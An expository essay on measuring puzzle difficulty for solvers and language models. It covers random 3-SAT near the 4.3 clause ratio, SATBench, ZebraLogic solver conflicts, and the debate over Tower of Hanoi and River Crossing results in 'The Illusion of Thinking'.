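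Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, showed how to generate hard formulas directly. They gave every clause exactly three literals, varied the ratio of clauses to variables, and counted how often the Davis–Putnam procedure called itself, which is roughly the number of values it tried. The count was low at low ratios, peaked at about 4.3 clauses per variable, and fell at higher ratios. They proposed hard formulas generated this way as a benchmark for SAT programs.

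### Fifty variables

The average number of solutions indicates how tightly the clauses constrain a formula. A clause with three literals excludes one of the eight combinations of values for its variables, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. Fifty variables have 2^50 assignments, about 10^15, so a formula with m clauses has 2^50 × (7/8)^m solutions on average.

| Clauses | Clauses per variable | Average number of solutions | Does a typical formula have a solution? |
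|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1.8 billion | Yes |
| 200 | 4 | 2,800 | Almost always |
| 215 | 4.3 | 380 | Uncertain |
| 250 | 5 | 3.6 | Rarely |
| 400 | 8 | 0.000000007 | No |

The row for 250 clauses shows an average of 3.6 solutions, although Hayes notes that few such formulas have any. This happens because a small number of formulas with many solutions raise the average.

With 100 clauses, most variables appear in only a few clauses and conflicts are rare, so the program usually reaches one of the many solutions with little or no backtracking. Calabro, Impagliazzo and Paturi (2006) add that one can set many of the variables arbitrarily, so the problem effectively has fewer variables than it seems to.

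With 400 clauses, guessing the values of a few variables forces the values of many others, and a contradiction soon follows. Each contradiction rules out a huge number of assignments, so the program quickly proves that no solution exists.

Near 215 clauses, neither of these things happens. A formula has few solutions or none, but many assignments satisfy all but a few clauses. The program often sets most of the variables before it finds a contradiction, so it does a lot of work before it can reject a wrong guess. The peak that Prates and Lamb found in Sudoku, at 26 or 27 clues, has a similar explanation.

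In Hayes's curves, the peak effort grows sharply with the number of variables, while the effort at low ratios of clauses to variables stays small. For very large formulas, the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable happens at a ratio of about 4.267, but for formulas with 10 variables it is gradual.

Cheeseman and colleagues conjectured that such transitions separate NP-complete problems from those that can be solved quickly. Hayes describes exceptions in both directions. 2-SAT has a transition but can be solved quickly. The travelling salesman problem is NP-complete, but its hard instances do not cluster at a transition.

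### What benchmark makers should report

The number of variables and clauses is not enough to tell whether a random formula is hard. A 50-variable formula with 400 three-literal clauses is nearly twice as long as one with 215, but usually much easier. Size matters a great deal when the ratio of clauses to variables is 4.3, but much less when it is 2. Anyone who publishes a set of random formulas should therefore state the ratio, how the generator chooses clause lengths, and whether it discards any formulas, such as those without a solution. A measured count of solver calls is better still, and most analyses report its median rather than its mean.

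None of this gives a rule for formulas that people write for a purpose. t-dillon's minimal list of Sudoku rules has 729 variables and 8,829 clauses, or about 12 clauses per variable. A random 3-SAT formula with that ratio would almost certainly have no solution, but a proper Sudoku always has one. The ratios are not really comparable, because nearly all the Sudoku clauses have only two literals and they follow a regular pattern.

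Formulas from practical work, such as checking chip designs, are often easier than their size suggests. Solvers can handle many that have hundreds of thousands of variables, yet fail on random formulas that have fewer than a thousand variables and lie near the threshold. Regular structure can also make a small formula hard, as with the pigeonhole principle, so one has to run a solver to find out how hard a formula is.

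### Language models near the threshold

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models struggle with the same random formulas as search programs do. They generated about 5,000 formulas with up to 10 variables and between 1 and 11 clauses per variable. In one version, each clause became a person who likes some foods and dislikes others, and the model had to choose a menu that satisfied at least one of each person's preferences or report that no such menu existed.

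GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high ratios, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the threshold. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, also did worse near the threshold, though it was still more accurate there than the other models were on easy formulas. The formulas are longest at high ratios, where accuracy recovered, so length alone can't explain the drop. Hazra and colleagues conclude that the formulas' inherent hardness explains it better than their size.

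For the four weaker models, however, a system that never searches could produce a similar curve. With 10 variables and 10 clauses, random values satisfy the formula about 26% of the time, and choosing them with a little care helps a lot. At high ratios, a model can score well by always answering that there is no solution. Hazra and colleagues suggest that models may associate long inputs with unsatisfiable formulas. Neither approach works well at intermediate ratios. With 43 clauses, random values succeed about 0.3% of the time, and many formulas have a solution. Always answering "no solution" would have scored about 50% at the point where half the formulas are satisfiable. The models scored 10%, so they probably mostly offered menus that didn't work.

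The formulas are also very small. Ten variables have only 1,024 assignments, so even a program that checks them all finishes immediately, and the solver's peak is much lower than it would be with 50 variables.

There is better evidence that R1 searches. It wrote more on formulas in the hard region, and its accuracy hardly depended on how many solutions a formula had, whereas the other models did better when there were many. In the reasoning that Hazra and colleagues examined, R1 looked for one-literal clauses, tried values, identified contradictions and backtracked. It made the mistakes of a careless search, sometimes stopping before it had tried every branch, overlooking a clause, or treating a value as set after undoing it. GPT-4o made greedy choices and did not backtrack.

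### SATBench

*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,100 puzzles made from random formulas. GPT-4o wrote a story for each formula and turned every clause into a condition, such as "Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz". The model under test must say whether all the conditions can be true together, so guessing scores 50%. Puzzles are rated easy if they have 4 to 19 clauses, medium if they have 20 to 30, and hard if they have 31 to 50.

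| Model | Easy, all puzzles | Hard, all puzzles | Hard, satisfiable | Hard, unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 50.0% | 81.1% | 18.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91.1% | 62.3% | 82.5% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.5% | 77.5% | 71.4% | 83.6% |
| o4-mini | 97.6% | 78.0% | 91.1% | 65.0% |

Accuracy falls as the number of clauses grows, and Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the clause count controls difficulty. They also find that models do worse on unsatisfiable puzzles, and suggest that this is because proving that no solution exists can require searching through all the possibilities.

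A simpler explanation for GPT-4o's results is that it could not tell the hard satisfiable puzzles from the unsatisfiable ones. It was right on 81.1% of the former and wrong on 81.1% of the latter, so it answered "satisfiable" equally often in both cases. R1 did better on the unsatisfiable puzzles, which would be surprising if they demanded much more search. Wei and colleagues note a bias towards answering "satisfiable". Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right answer for 83.0% of the satisfiable puzzles, but a second model that checked its reasoning accepted its solution as valid for only 46.1% of them.

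The SATBench puzzles may also need little search. Wei and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of search "akin to backtracking", but they grade the puzzles by clause count rather than solver effort. The average puzzle has 35.8 variables and 20.6 clauses, or about 0.58 clauses per variable. The effective ratio would be higher if some variables occur in no clause, but it is probably still far below 4.3. At such a low ratio, nearly all random formulas with three literals per clause are satisfiable. About half of the SATBench puzzles are not, so their formulas must contain shorter clauses or clauses that conflict more often than they would by chance.

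One of the paper's own examples shows how easy an unsatisfiable formula can be. In terms of the story about musicians, its four conditions are:

- Carol performs in rock.
- Bob does not perform in jazz, or Alice does.
- Alice does not perform in jazz.
- Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz.

Carol performs in rock, so Bob must perform in jazz, so Alice must too, which contradicts the third condition. A program that applies Davis and Putnam's rule can solve this puzzle without guessing. Longer puzzles may require some guesses, and running a solver on all 2,100 would show how many.

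In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) used a form of item response theory to estimate the difficulty of 500 SATBench puzzles from the results of 32 models. Puzzles with more clauses were generally harder, with a rank correlation of 0.56 between clause count and estimated difficulty. The ordinary correlation was 0.59, so clause count accounts for only about a third of the variation in difficulty.

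### The solver's peak or the length of the puzzle

In Hazra and colleagues' test, accuracy fell on the formulas that were hardest for the solver, while in SATBench it fell as the puzzles got longer. These results are compatible. SATBench probably contains few formulas near the threshold, so a drop there would be hard to see. A model that reads 40 conditions also has more chances to overlook one, even if the puzzle needs little search. R1's mistakes on the short formulas included overlooked clauses too.

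A better test would keep the length fixed. Formulas with 60 three-literal clauses could have 30, 14 or 8 variables, for clause-to-variable ratios of 2, about 4.3 and 7.5. If only length mattered, accuracy would be the same for all three. The test should also require either a solution or a set of clauses that can't all be true together, so that a model gets no credit for a lucky guess of yes or no.

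Newer models do well on SATBench. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) tested several on 525 of the puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna 92.0%, while the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56.0%. The best score in the original paper was o4-mini's 89.4%, on the full set. These results show that current models can keep track of many conditions, but they don't show how the models would do on formulas with 50 variables and 215 clauses.

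Sun and Meel also trained a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write each puzzle as a formula and pass it to a solver. It scored 97.2%, the highest in their comparison. The solver does all the searching, so the score measures how well the model translates the story. Its formula was logically equivalent to the original in 94.0% of cases. When Sun and Meel trained the model without a reward for equivalence, it answered 91.2% of the puzzles correctly, but only 80.6% of its formulas were equivalent. It therefore gave the right answer on at least a tenth of the puzzles after translating the story incorrectly.

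## Zebra puzzles graded by size and by solver conflicts

In a zebra puzzle, several people live in a row of houses, and the solver must use a list of clues to work out who lives where, what each person drinks, which pet each one keeps and so on. No two people share a drink or a pet, and the clues allow only one answer. In the best-known version, there are five houses and the solver must find out who owns the zebra.

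These puzzles suit tests of language models because the clues are ordinary sentences and a program can check the answers. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) published 1,000 of them and graded each by the size of its search space and by the effort a solver needs to solve it. SATBench graded its puzzles only by clause count.

### A puzzle with three houses

One of the puzzles has three houses, numbered from left to right. The residents are Arnold, Eric and Peter. They drink milk, tea and water, and their hobbies are cooking, gardening and photography. In slightly shortened form, the clues are:

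1. Arnold does not live in house 1.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer does not live in house 1.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker does not live in house 2.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left (clue 4), so they can't live in house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2, which leaves house 3. The milk drinker is Eric (clue 2), and the cook lives next door in house 2. Arnold can't live in house 1 (clue 1) or in Eric's house, so he lives in house 2 and drinks water (clue 5). That leaves house 1 and the tea for Peter. The photographer doesn't live in house 1 (clue 3) or in house 2, where the cook lives, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener.

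| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Peter | Arnold | Eric |
| Drink | tea | water | milk |
| Hobby | gardening | cooking | photography |

Every step is forced, so the puzzle can be solved without guessing. Removing any one of the six clues would allow more than one solution.

### Counting the candidates

Three names can go into three houses in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, written 3!. The same is true of the drinks and the hobbies, so the puzzle has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 candidate answers. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M candidate answers.

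| Houses | Attributes | Candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 216 |
| 3 | 4 | 1,296 |
| 4 | 3 | 13,824 |
| 5 | 5 | about 25 billion (120^5) |
| 6 | 6 | about 1.4 × 10^17 |

The formula ignores the clues, so a trivial puzzle can have a huge search space. A puzzle with five houses and five attributes has 25 billion candidates even when its clues are 20 statements of the form "The tea drinker lives in house 3", four for each attribute. All 20 clues are necessary, but the solver only has to copy them into the grid and fill in the last value of each attribute.

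Size ranks ordinary puzzles roughly in order of difficulty but exaggerates the differences between them. Hugging Face's *ZebraLogic* (2024), a blog post introducing the benchmark, reports that its creator needed about 15 seconds to solve a 2×2 puzzle, a minute and a half for 3×3 and 10 to 15 minutes for 4×4. From 2×2 to 4×4, the solving time grew 40- to 60-fold, while the search space grew about 83,000-fold.

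### How ZebraLogic makes and grades its puzzles

To make a puzzle, the program chooses the attributes, fills in a grid at random and lists all the clues that are true of it. It then picks a clue at random and removes it if a solver confirms that the rest still allow only one solution. It repeats this until it can't remove any more. The random choice is weighted towards simple clue types, such as those that name a house, so the program tends to remove these first. Finished puzzles have 10.4 clues on average. ZebraLogic contains 40 puzzles for each of the 25 sizes from 2×2 to 6×6.

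To measure solver effort, Lin and colleagues counted conflicts in Z3, a general-purpose solver from Microsoft. A conflict occurs when the values Z3 has assigned so far contradict one of the puzzle's conditions, so that it has to backtrack. A guess may lead to a conflict, but a lucky one leads to none. After each conflict, Z3 adds a condition that excludes the combination responsible, so it may need far fewer attempts than a plain backtracking program.

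Because the conflict count depends partly on chance, Lin and colleagues ran Z3 on each puzzle 32 times and averaged the counts. Puzzles with an average of zero can usually be solved by deduction alone, as in the three-house example.

### Scores by size

Lin and colleagues put the puzzles into four bands by number of candidates. Small puzzles have fewer than 1,000, medium ones fewer than a million, large ones fewer than 10 billion, and extra-large ones 10 billion or more.

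| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Extra-large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.6% |

The overall score depends heavily on easy puzzles. The small and medium bands contain 600 of the 1,000 puzzles, so a model could score 60% without solving any larger ones.

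Most models struggled once a puzzle had more than about 10 million candidates or 20 conflicts. Lin and colleagues called this decline the "curse of complexity" and suggested that it reflects inherent constraints on the reasoning of current language models. But with more attempts, the models could solve many of the puzzles they had failed. GPT-4o solved 19.6% of the medium puzzles in one attempt and 92.9% in at least one of 128 attempts. On extra-large puzzles, the extra attempts raised its score only from 0.5% to 7.0%.

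Later models have raised the limit considerably. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini-high led the official leaderboard in June 2026 with 91.7%. That model dates from January 2025, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to current systems. LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic Leaderboard* lists Qwen3 VL 235B Thinking at 97.3% and Qwen3-235B-Instruct at 95.0%, although both are smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Even if every puzzle the first model failed was extra-large, it would still have solved 86.5% of that band. *Flow Reasoning Models* reports that a much smaller specialised network, with 25 million parameters, solved 100% of a different set of zebra puzzles, from 3×3 to 6×6, after training on a collection of about 1.5 million.

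Some failures on large puzzles come from limits on answer length. When Skaisgiris and colleagues limited unaided models to 4,096 tokens on ZebraLogic, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B solved 35.5% of the puzzles, while the ordinary version solved 70.9%. They suggest that extended reasoning confuses the model, but it more likely ran out of tokens, since o1-preview averaged over 5,300 hidden tokens per puzzle in Lin and colleagues' tests.

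### Reading the clues and solving the puzzle

Skaisgiris and colleagues also built a system in which the language model only translates the clues and an exact solver searches for the solution. Large puzzles might be hard because they have more clues to read or because they take more work to solve, and this system helps separate the two reasons.

Reading the puzzles accounts for little of the drop in accuracy as ZebraLogic puzzles get larger. Qwen3-30B-Instruct fell from 99.4% on small puzzles to 6.5% on extra-large ones without the solver, but only from 98.4% to 88.5% with it. With the solver, Devstral Small 2 scored 97.5% on small puzzles, 96.5% on extra-large ones, and 97.9% overall.

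Skaisgiris and colleagues then made ZebraExtreme, a set of 400 puzzles with seven or eight houses and up to 10^46 candidates, graded by size alone. Their best system solved 94.2% of the smaller puzzles and 70.6% of the larger ones. The language model does no searching here, so the decline must have other causes, such as mistranslated clues or answers that grow too long. *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (2025) reports a similar result for a Llama model that writes puzzles as code for a solver, where grid size affected success more than the difficulty ratings people had given the puzzles did.

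Size can therefore predict a model's failures even when the size of the search space isn't what causes them.

### Equal size, different numbers of conflicts

In Lin and colleagues' results, accuracy falls as puzzles get larger and as solver conflicts increase. Larger puzzles also tend to cause more conflicts, so these scores can't show whether conflicts explain anything about accuracy that size does not. Testing that requires comparing puzzles of the same size.

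In *SMTrap*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured solver conflicts in puzzles with nine houses and nine attributes, all of which have about 10^50 candidate solutions. Two of these puzzles had 60 clues each, but one caused 290 conflicts and the other 5,720, an about 20-fold difference that neither the size of the search space nor the number of clues would have predicted.

They also gave zebra puzzles with up to 1,200 conflicts to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models' answers generally got longer as the number of conflicts rose, though unevenly. The number of conflicts predicted answer length better than the number of guesses or propagation steps did. In Lin and colleagues' tests, o1-preview had written about 400 hidden tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, but its output levelled off above 30. The newer models' answers kept getting longer well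 past 30 conflicts. Longer answers show that a model did more work, but they don't show that it was more likely to fail.

*Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced ZebraLogic-Hard, which contains 500 puzzles in the original format. Their search spaces are broadly similar in size to ZebraLogic's, but they cause substantially more Z3 conflicts. GPT-5.4 Thinking solved 73.2% of them, a smaller share than the much older o3-mini-high solves on the original benchmark. This is some evidence that size does not determine difficulty, because if it did, the newer model should have done at least as well.

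This comparison is indirect because it involves two models and two test procedures. Puzzles with more conflicts may also have longer or vaguer lists of clues. Still, the comparison suggests that conflicts explain failures that size does not. Jeon and colleagues call their harder set simply "ZebraLogic" in most of the paper, which matters when comparing scores.

Llama and LLaDA, two 8-billion-parameter models, were trained on the same 30,000 puzzles. Llama, which writes its answer from left to right, solved 34.6% of the hard set, and still only 36.6% when it could retry after a program identified exactly which clues its answer violated. LLaDA, which can fill in the cells in any order, solved 78.4% by always filling the cell it was most confident about, and 90.4% when it could also look ahead and undo doubtful entries.

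LLaDA had most of its advantage before it could undo entries, even though undoing would seem most useful on puzzles with many conflicts. It may have avoided many of the conflicts by filling in the most certain cells first, as a person would. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is uneven because GPT-5.4 had no special training on these puzzles.

### Vague clues, distractors and enumeration

The kind of clue matters as well as the number of clues. Suppose a puzzle has five houses, and a clue relates a drink to a pet. Without the clue, there are 5 × 5 = 25 ways to place the drink and the pet. The table shows how many remain with the clue.

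| Clue | Placements left |
|---|---|
| The tea drinker lives directly to the left of the cat owner | 4 |
| The tea drinker owns the cat | 5 |
| One house separates them | 6 |
| They live next to each other | 8 |
| The tea drinker lives somewhere to the left of the cat owner | 10 |
| The tea drinker does not own the cat | 20 |

Search-space size treats all six alike. A conflict count reflects the difference indirectly, because vague clues usually force fewer moves.

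In *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, Beyer and Reed (2025) sorted puzzles into 12 levels by how little their clues reveal. Llama 3.3 70B filled in 57% of the cells correctly at the first level and 31% at the last. But some of the vaguer clue types only work in larger grids, so the levels also differ in average puzzle size. Beyer and Reed conclude that accuracy depends mainly on the number of items in the puzzle.

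Neither puzzle size nor solver conflicts capture the effect of irrelevant text. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) reports that adding five uninformative clues lowered o3-mini's accuracy on 4×5 puzzles by about 15 percentage points. Such clues leave the search space unchanged and give a solver nothing new to deduce. *CogniLoad* (2025) uses a different kind of logic puzzle in which researchers can separately set the length, logical difficulty and share of irrelevant statements, making their effects easier to distinguish.

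Familiar wording can matter even more. GPT-4o was nearly perfect on Einstein's riddle, a famous 5×5 puzzle that circulates online. When Beyer and Reed replaced all five categories but kept the logic the same, GPT-4o did little better than chance (20% of cells correct).

A model may also search when it doesn't need to. Yang and colleagues classified the steps in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reasoning on 200 zebra puzzles, and 96% of them involved proposing a value, checking it against the clues, finding a contradiction or revising the attempt. That figure probably overstates how much the model searched, since solving a puzzle purely by deduction also involves checking clues. But if a model tests possibilities one by one, a puzzle with zero conflicts can still take it a long time. Names can be ordered 120 ways across five houses and 720 ways across six, so the number of houses may be a better guide to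 difficulty for such a model than the number of conflicts in Z3.

A model that lists possibilities can also skip one. Lin and colleagues describe a case in which o1 ruled out houses 1, 4 and 5 for Bob and, without ever mentioning house 2, concluded that he must live in house 3, which happened to be right.

### Conflicts on other kinds of problem

*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) found that solver conflicts did not predict language models' accuracy on logical formulas. The formulas describe networks whose connections are either on or off. Each point in a network requires an odd or an even number of its connections to be on, and Verma chose these requirements so that they cannot all be met. The solver Glucose ran into up to 51 times as many conflicts on formulas based on heavily interlinked networks as on formulas of similar size and density based on ladder-shaped networks. Two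 models were 20 and 17 percentage points more accurate on the ladder formulas, but a third was 32 points less accurate on them.

In this case a high conflict count partly reflects a weakness of the solver. Every connection joins two points, so the numbers of connections at all the points must add up to an even number. The requirements add up to an odd number, so they contradict one another. A person who notices this can reject both kinds of formula at once, but Glucose can't use the argument directly. The models only had to say whether a solution existed, so they may have guessed rather than searched. In a separate test, Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the parts of some pigeonhole formulas without changing their logic, and Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 100% to about 7%.

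Conflicts may be a poor measure of difficulty for people, too. In *Evaluating SAT Solver Metrics as Predictors of Human-Perceived Nonogram Difficulty*, He, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested 67 students on nonograms, where numbers beside each row and column give the lengths of the runs of filled cells. The six puzzles had low, medium or high conflict counts. The rank correlation between conflicts and the difficulty students reported was zero, although six puzzles are too few to rule out a moderate link. The strategy students mentioned most often was to start with a line whose clues determine it completely. Conflict counts don't show whether a puzzle has such a line.

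A generator can instead grade puzzles by the deductions they require. *ClassicLogic* (2026) describes one for number puzzles and similar grids. The generator starts with a completed grid and removes a clue only if a solver limited to the techniques allowed at the chosen level can still finish the puzzle. No puzzle then requires a harder technique, but a language model that hasn't learned the permitted ones may still have to search.

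## Mazes, Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing graded by solution length

The answer to a maze, Tower of Hanoi or River Crossing puzzle is a sequence of moves, and benchmark makers often grade these puzzles by the length of the shortest solution. A puzzle that takes 1,000 moves is harder than one that takes 11 in the sense that the solver has more chances to slip, but the number of moves doesn't show how hard each move is to find.

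### Tower of Hanoi

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the left peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the right peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The largest disk can move from the left peg to the right only when all the others are on the middle peg. To move n disks, the solver therefore moves n − 1 disks to the middle, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. The number of moves is M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes 1 move, so two disks take 3, three take 7, and n take 2^n − 1. Ten disks take 1,023.

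This is the solution for three disks, numbered from the smallest:

| Move | Disk | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | left | right |
| 2 | 2 | left | middle |
| 3 | 1 | right | middle |
| 4 | 3 | left | right |
| 5 | 1 | middle | left |
| 6 | 2 | middle | right |
| 7 | 1 | left | right |

In Tower of Hanoi, the smallest disk moves every other turn, cycling left, right, middle if the number of disks is odd and in the opposite direction if it is even. The turns in between require no choice, because only one legal move leaves the smallest disk where it is. A solver can follow this rule through all 1,023 moves for ten disks without guessing.

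### River Crossing

In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, which can't travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With three pairs and a boat for two, the shortest solution has 11 crossings. In the table, a, b and c are the actors, and A, B and C are their agents.

| Crossing | In the boat | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards |
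|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b go over | A B C c | a b |
| 2 | a returns | A B C a c | b |
| 3 | a, c go over | A B C | a b c |
| 4 | a returns | A B C a | b c |
| 5 | B, C go over | A a | B C b c |
| 6 | B, b return | A B a b | C c |
| 7 | A, B go over | a b | A B C c |
| 8 | c returns | a b c | A B C |
| 9 | a, b go over | c | A B C a b |
| 10 | a returns | a c | A B C b |
| 11 | a, c go over | – | A B C a b c |

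The sixth crossing is the awkward one. Four people are across, and somebody has to bring the boat back. If B returns alone, b is left with C. If b returns alone, b meets A without B. If B and C return, they undo the previous crossing. The only move that makes progress is to send a whole pair back, which leaves two people across. A solver that always tries to get as many people over as possible would miss this move.

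The solver therefore has to try out sequences of moves, but there are few to try. If there are agents on both banks, every actor is with at least one agent and so must be with their own, which means each bank holds only complete pairs. That leaves only 22 safe ways to divide the six people between the banks, or 44 positions counting the side the boat is on. A program that keeps a list of visited positions can check them all almost instantly. Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, by comparison, has 3^8 = 6,561 positions.

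### The accuracy collapse

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested language models on both puzzles. They also used Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides, and Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. They made each puzzle more complex by adding disks, pairs, checkers or blocks. For example, Checker Jumping with n checkers of each colour takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.

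The models tested were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning; DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its ordinary model V3; o3-mini; and a smaller model derived from R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move. It accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal, even if it wasn't the shortest, but a single illegal move made the attempt a failure.

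On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models. The reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles, and every model's accuracy fell to zero on large ones. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they were mostly far below their output limits. Shojaee and colleagues see this as evidence of a fundamental limit on how such models scale up their reasoning.

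Accuracy collapsed at very different solution lengths in different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. With ten disks, it usually made its first error around move 100. In River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, its moves were correct only up to about the fourth.

Some errors involved misreading the rules. In one attempt with only two pairs, Claude sent both actors across the river first, which is safe because both agents stay behind, and then reported a violation that did not exist.

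All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed don't show where current systems would fail. The dispute over what the failures meant still matters to anyone who grades puzzles by solution length.

### Output limits and small slips

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus. One objection is that the models failed on Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution takes 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, which is over the 64,000-token limit.

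Token limits can't explain a collapse at seven to nine disks, as Lawsen concedes, because the solution for eight disks needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen suggests that models choose to stop early, and cites a replication in which a model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This would explain incomplete lists of moves, and perhaps the falling amount of reasoning, but not wrong moves. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first error with eight disks typically came at around move 40 of 255. They also dropped the tests with more than 12 disks.

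Occasional slips explain more of the collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right with the same probability, whatever the size of the puzzle. Its chance of getting every move right is then:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

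Each additional disk in Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, so a model with a constant error rate per move seems to collapse within a few added disks. R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate, it would solve about 3% of attempts with nine disks, and 25 attempts are too few to reliably distinguish 3% from zero.

A constant error rate per move doesn't fit all the results. Claude's first error with ten disks came at around move 100, which suggests 99% accuracy per move. At that rate, it would have failed about a quarter of its attempts with five disks, more often than it did. With 12 disks, it sometimes failed before move 50. Its accuracy per move therefore seems to have fallen as the puzzles got larger.

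Shojaee and colleagues tested whether randomness caused the collapse. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the researchers reran R1 and made it always choose the most probable token. Its accuracy then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but a model can also make mistakes when its most probable token is wrong.

### Knowing the rule and following it

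Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models a method for solving Tower of Hanoi, written as a short recursive program in plain text. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, because following a method should take much less work than finding one.

Lawsen's test suggests that the models already knew the method and so would gain little from being given it. Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a program that prints the solution to Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. The models were right nearly every time and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a small number of trials.

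Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs probably occur in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. They may well be right. Still, the two tests together make it fairly clear that the models could state the rule for Tower of Hanoi, whether they had worked it out or remembered it, but could not apply it hundreds of times in a row without a mistake. Whether that counts as a failure of reasoning depends on whether one thinks reasoning includes accurate execution. Most people would probably not say that someone who lost track after 100 moves had misunderstood the puzzle.

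Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping to show that the result was not limited to Tower of Hanoi, and again, supplying a method did not help. They conclude that the models are generally weak at carrying out logical steps. However, the method they supplied for Checker Jumping is a plain backtracking search, which doesn't specify the right move, so the model still has to do all the searching. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models can follow a rule that determines each move.

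### River Crossings with no solution

Lawsen's most damaging objection concerns River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for puzzles with two or three pairs and a three-person boat for larger ones. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat. Their paper included such puzzles and counted every attempt as a failure, even if the model correctly said the task was impossible.

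Six pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, because each bank must consist of complete pairs whenever there are agents on both. At most three agents can make the first move to the other side, where they join their actors, so at most three complete pairs are then across. Someone must bring the boat back, and only sending one whole pair avoids breaking up a pair or giving up the progress. Four pairs are then on the starting bank. If one pair crosses, there are three pairs across again and nothing has changed. The only other way forward is for all the remaining agents to cross together, but there are four of them and the boat holds three. With five pairs, only three agents remain at this point, so they can cross.

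Shojaee and colleagues accept the correction and now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They add that their main finding stands because the models mostly failed starting at three pairs, where a solution exists. That is a fair reply about the collapse, but the impossible puzzles had made the failure look more extensive than it was. Running a search program on each puzzle before the test would have revealed the error.

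### Comparing different puzzles

The error rate seen in Tower of Hanoi is too low to explain the failures on River Crossing. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would complete 11 crossings about 90% of the time. Each crossing must have been much harder for the models than a move in Tower of Hanoi.

Lawsen's explanation is that the number of moves doesn't measure a puzzle's difficulty. In Tower of Hanoi, choosing the next move takes a small, fixed amount of work, while puzzles with shorter solutions can require a search. Lawsen makes the same point about Blocks World. The original prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is NP-hard to find, although near-shortest solutions are easy to find. The simulator accepted any valid solution, so a model that followed the instructions attempted a harder task than the one it was graded on. The revised paper's prompt no longer asks for the shortest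 solution.

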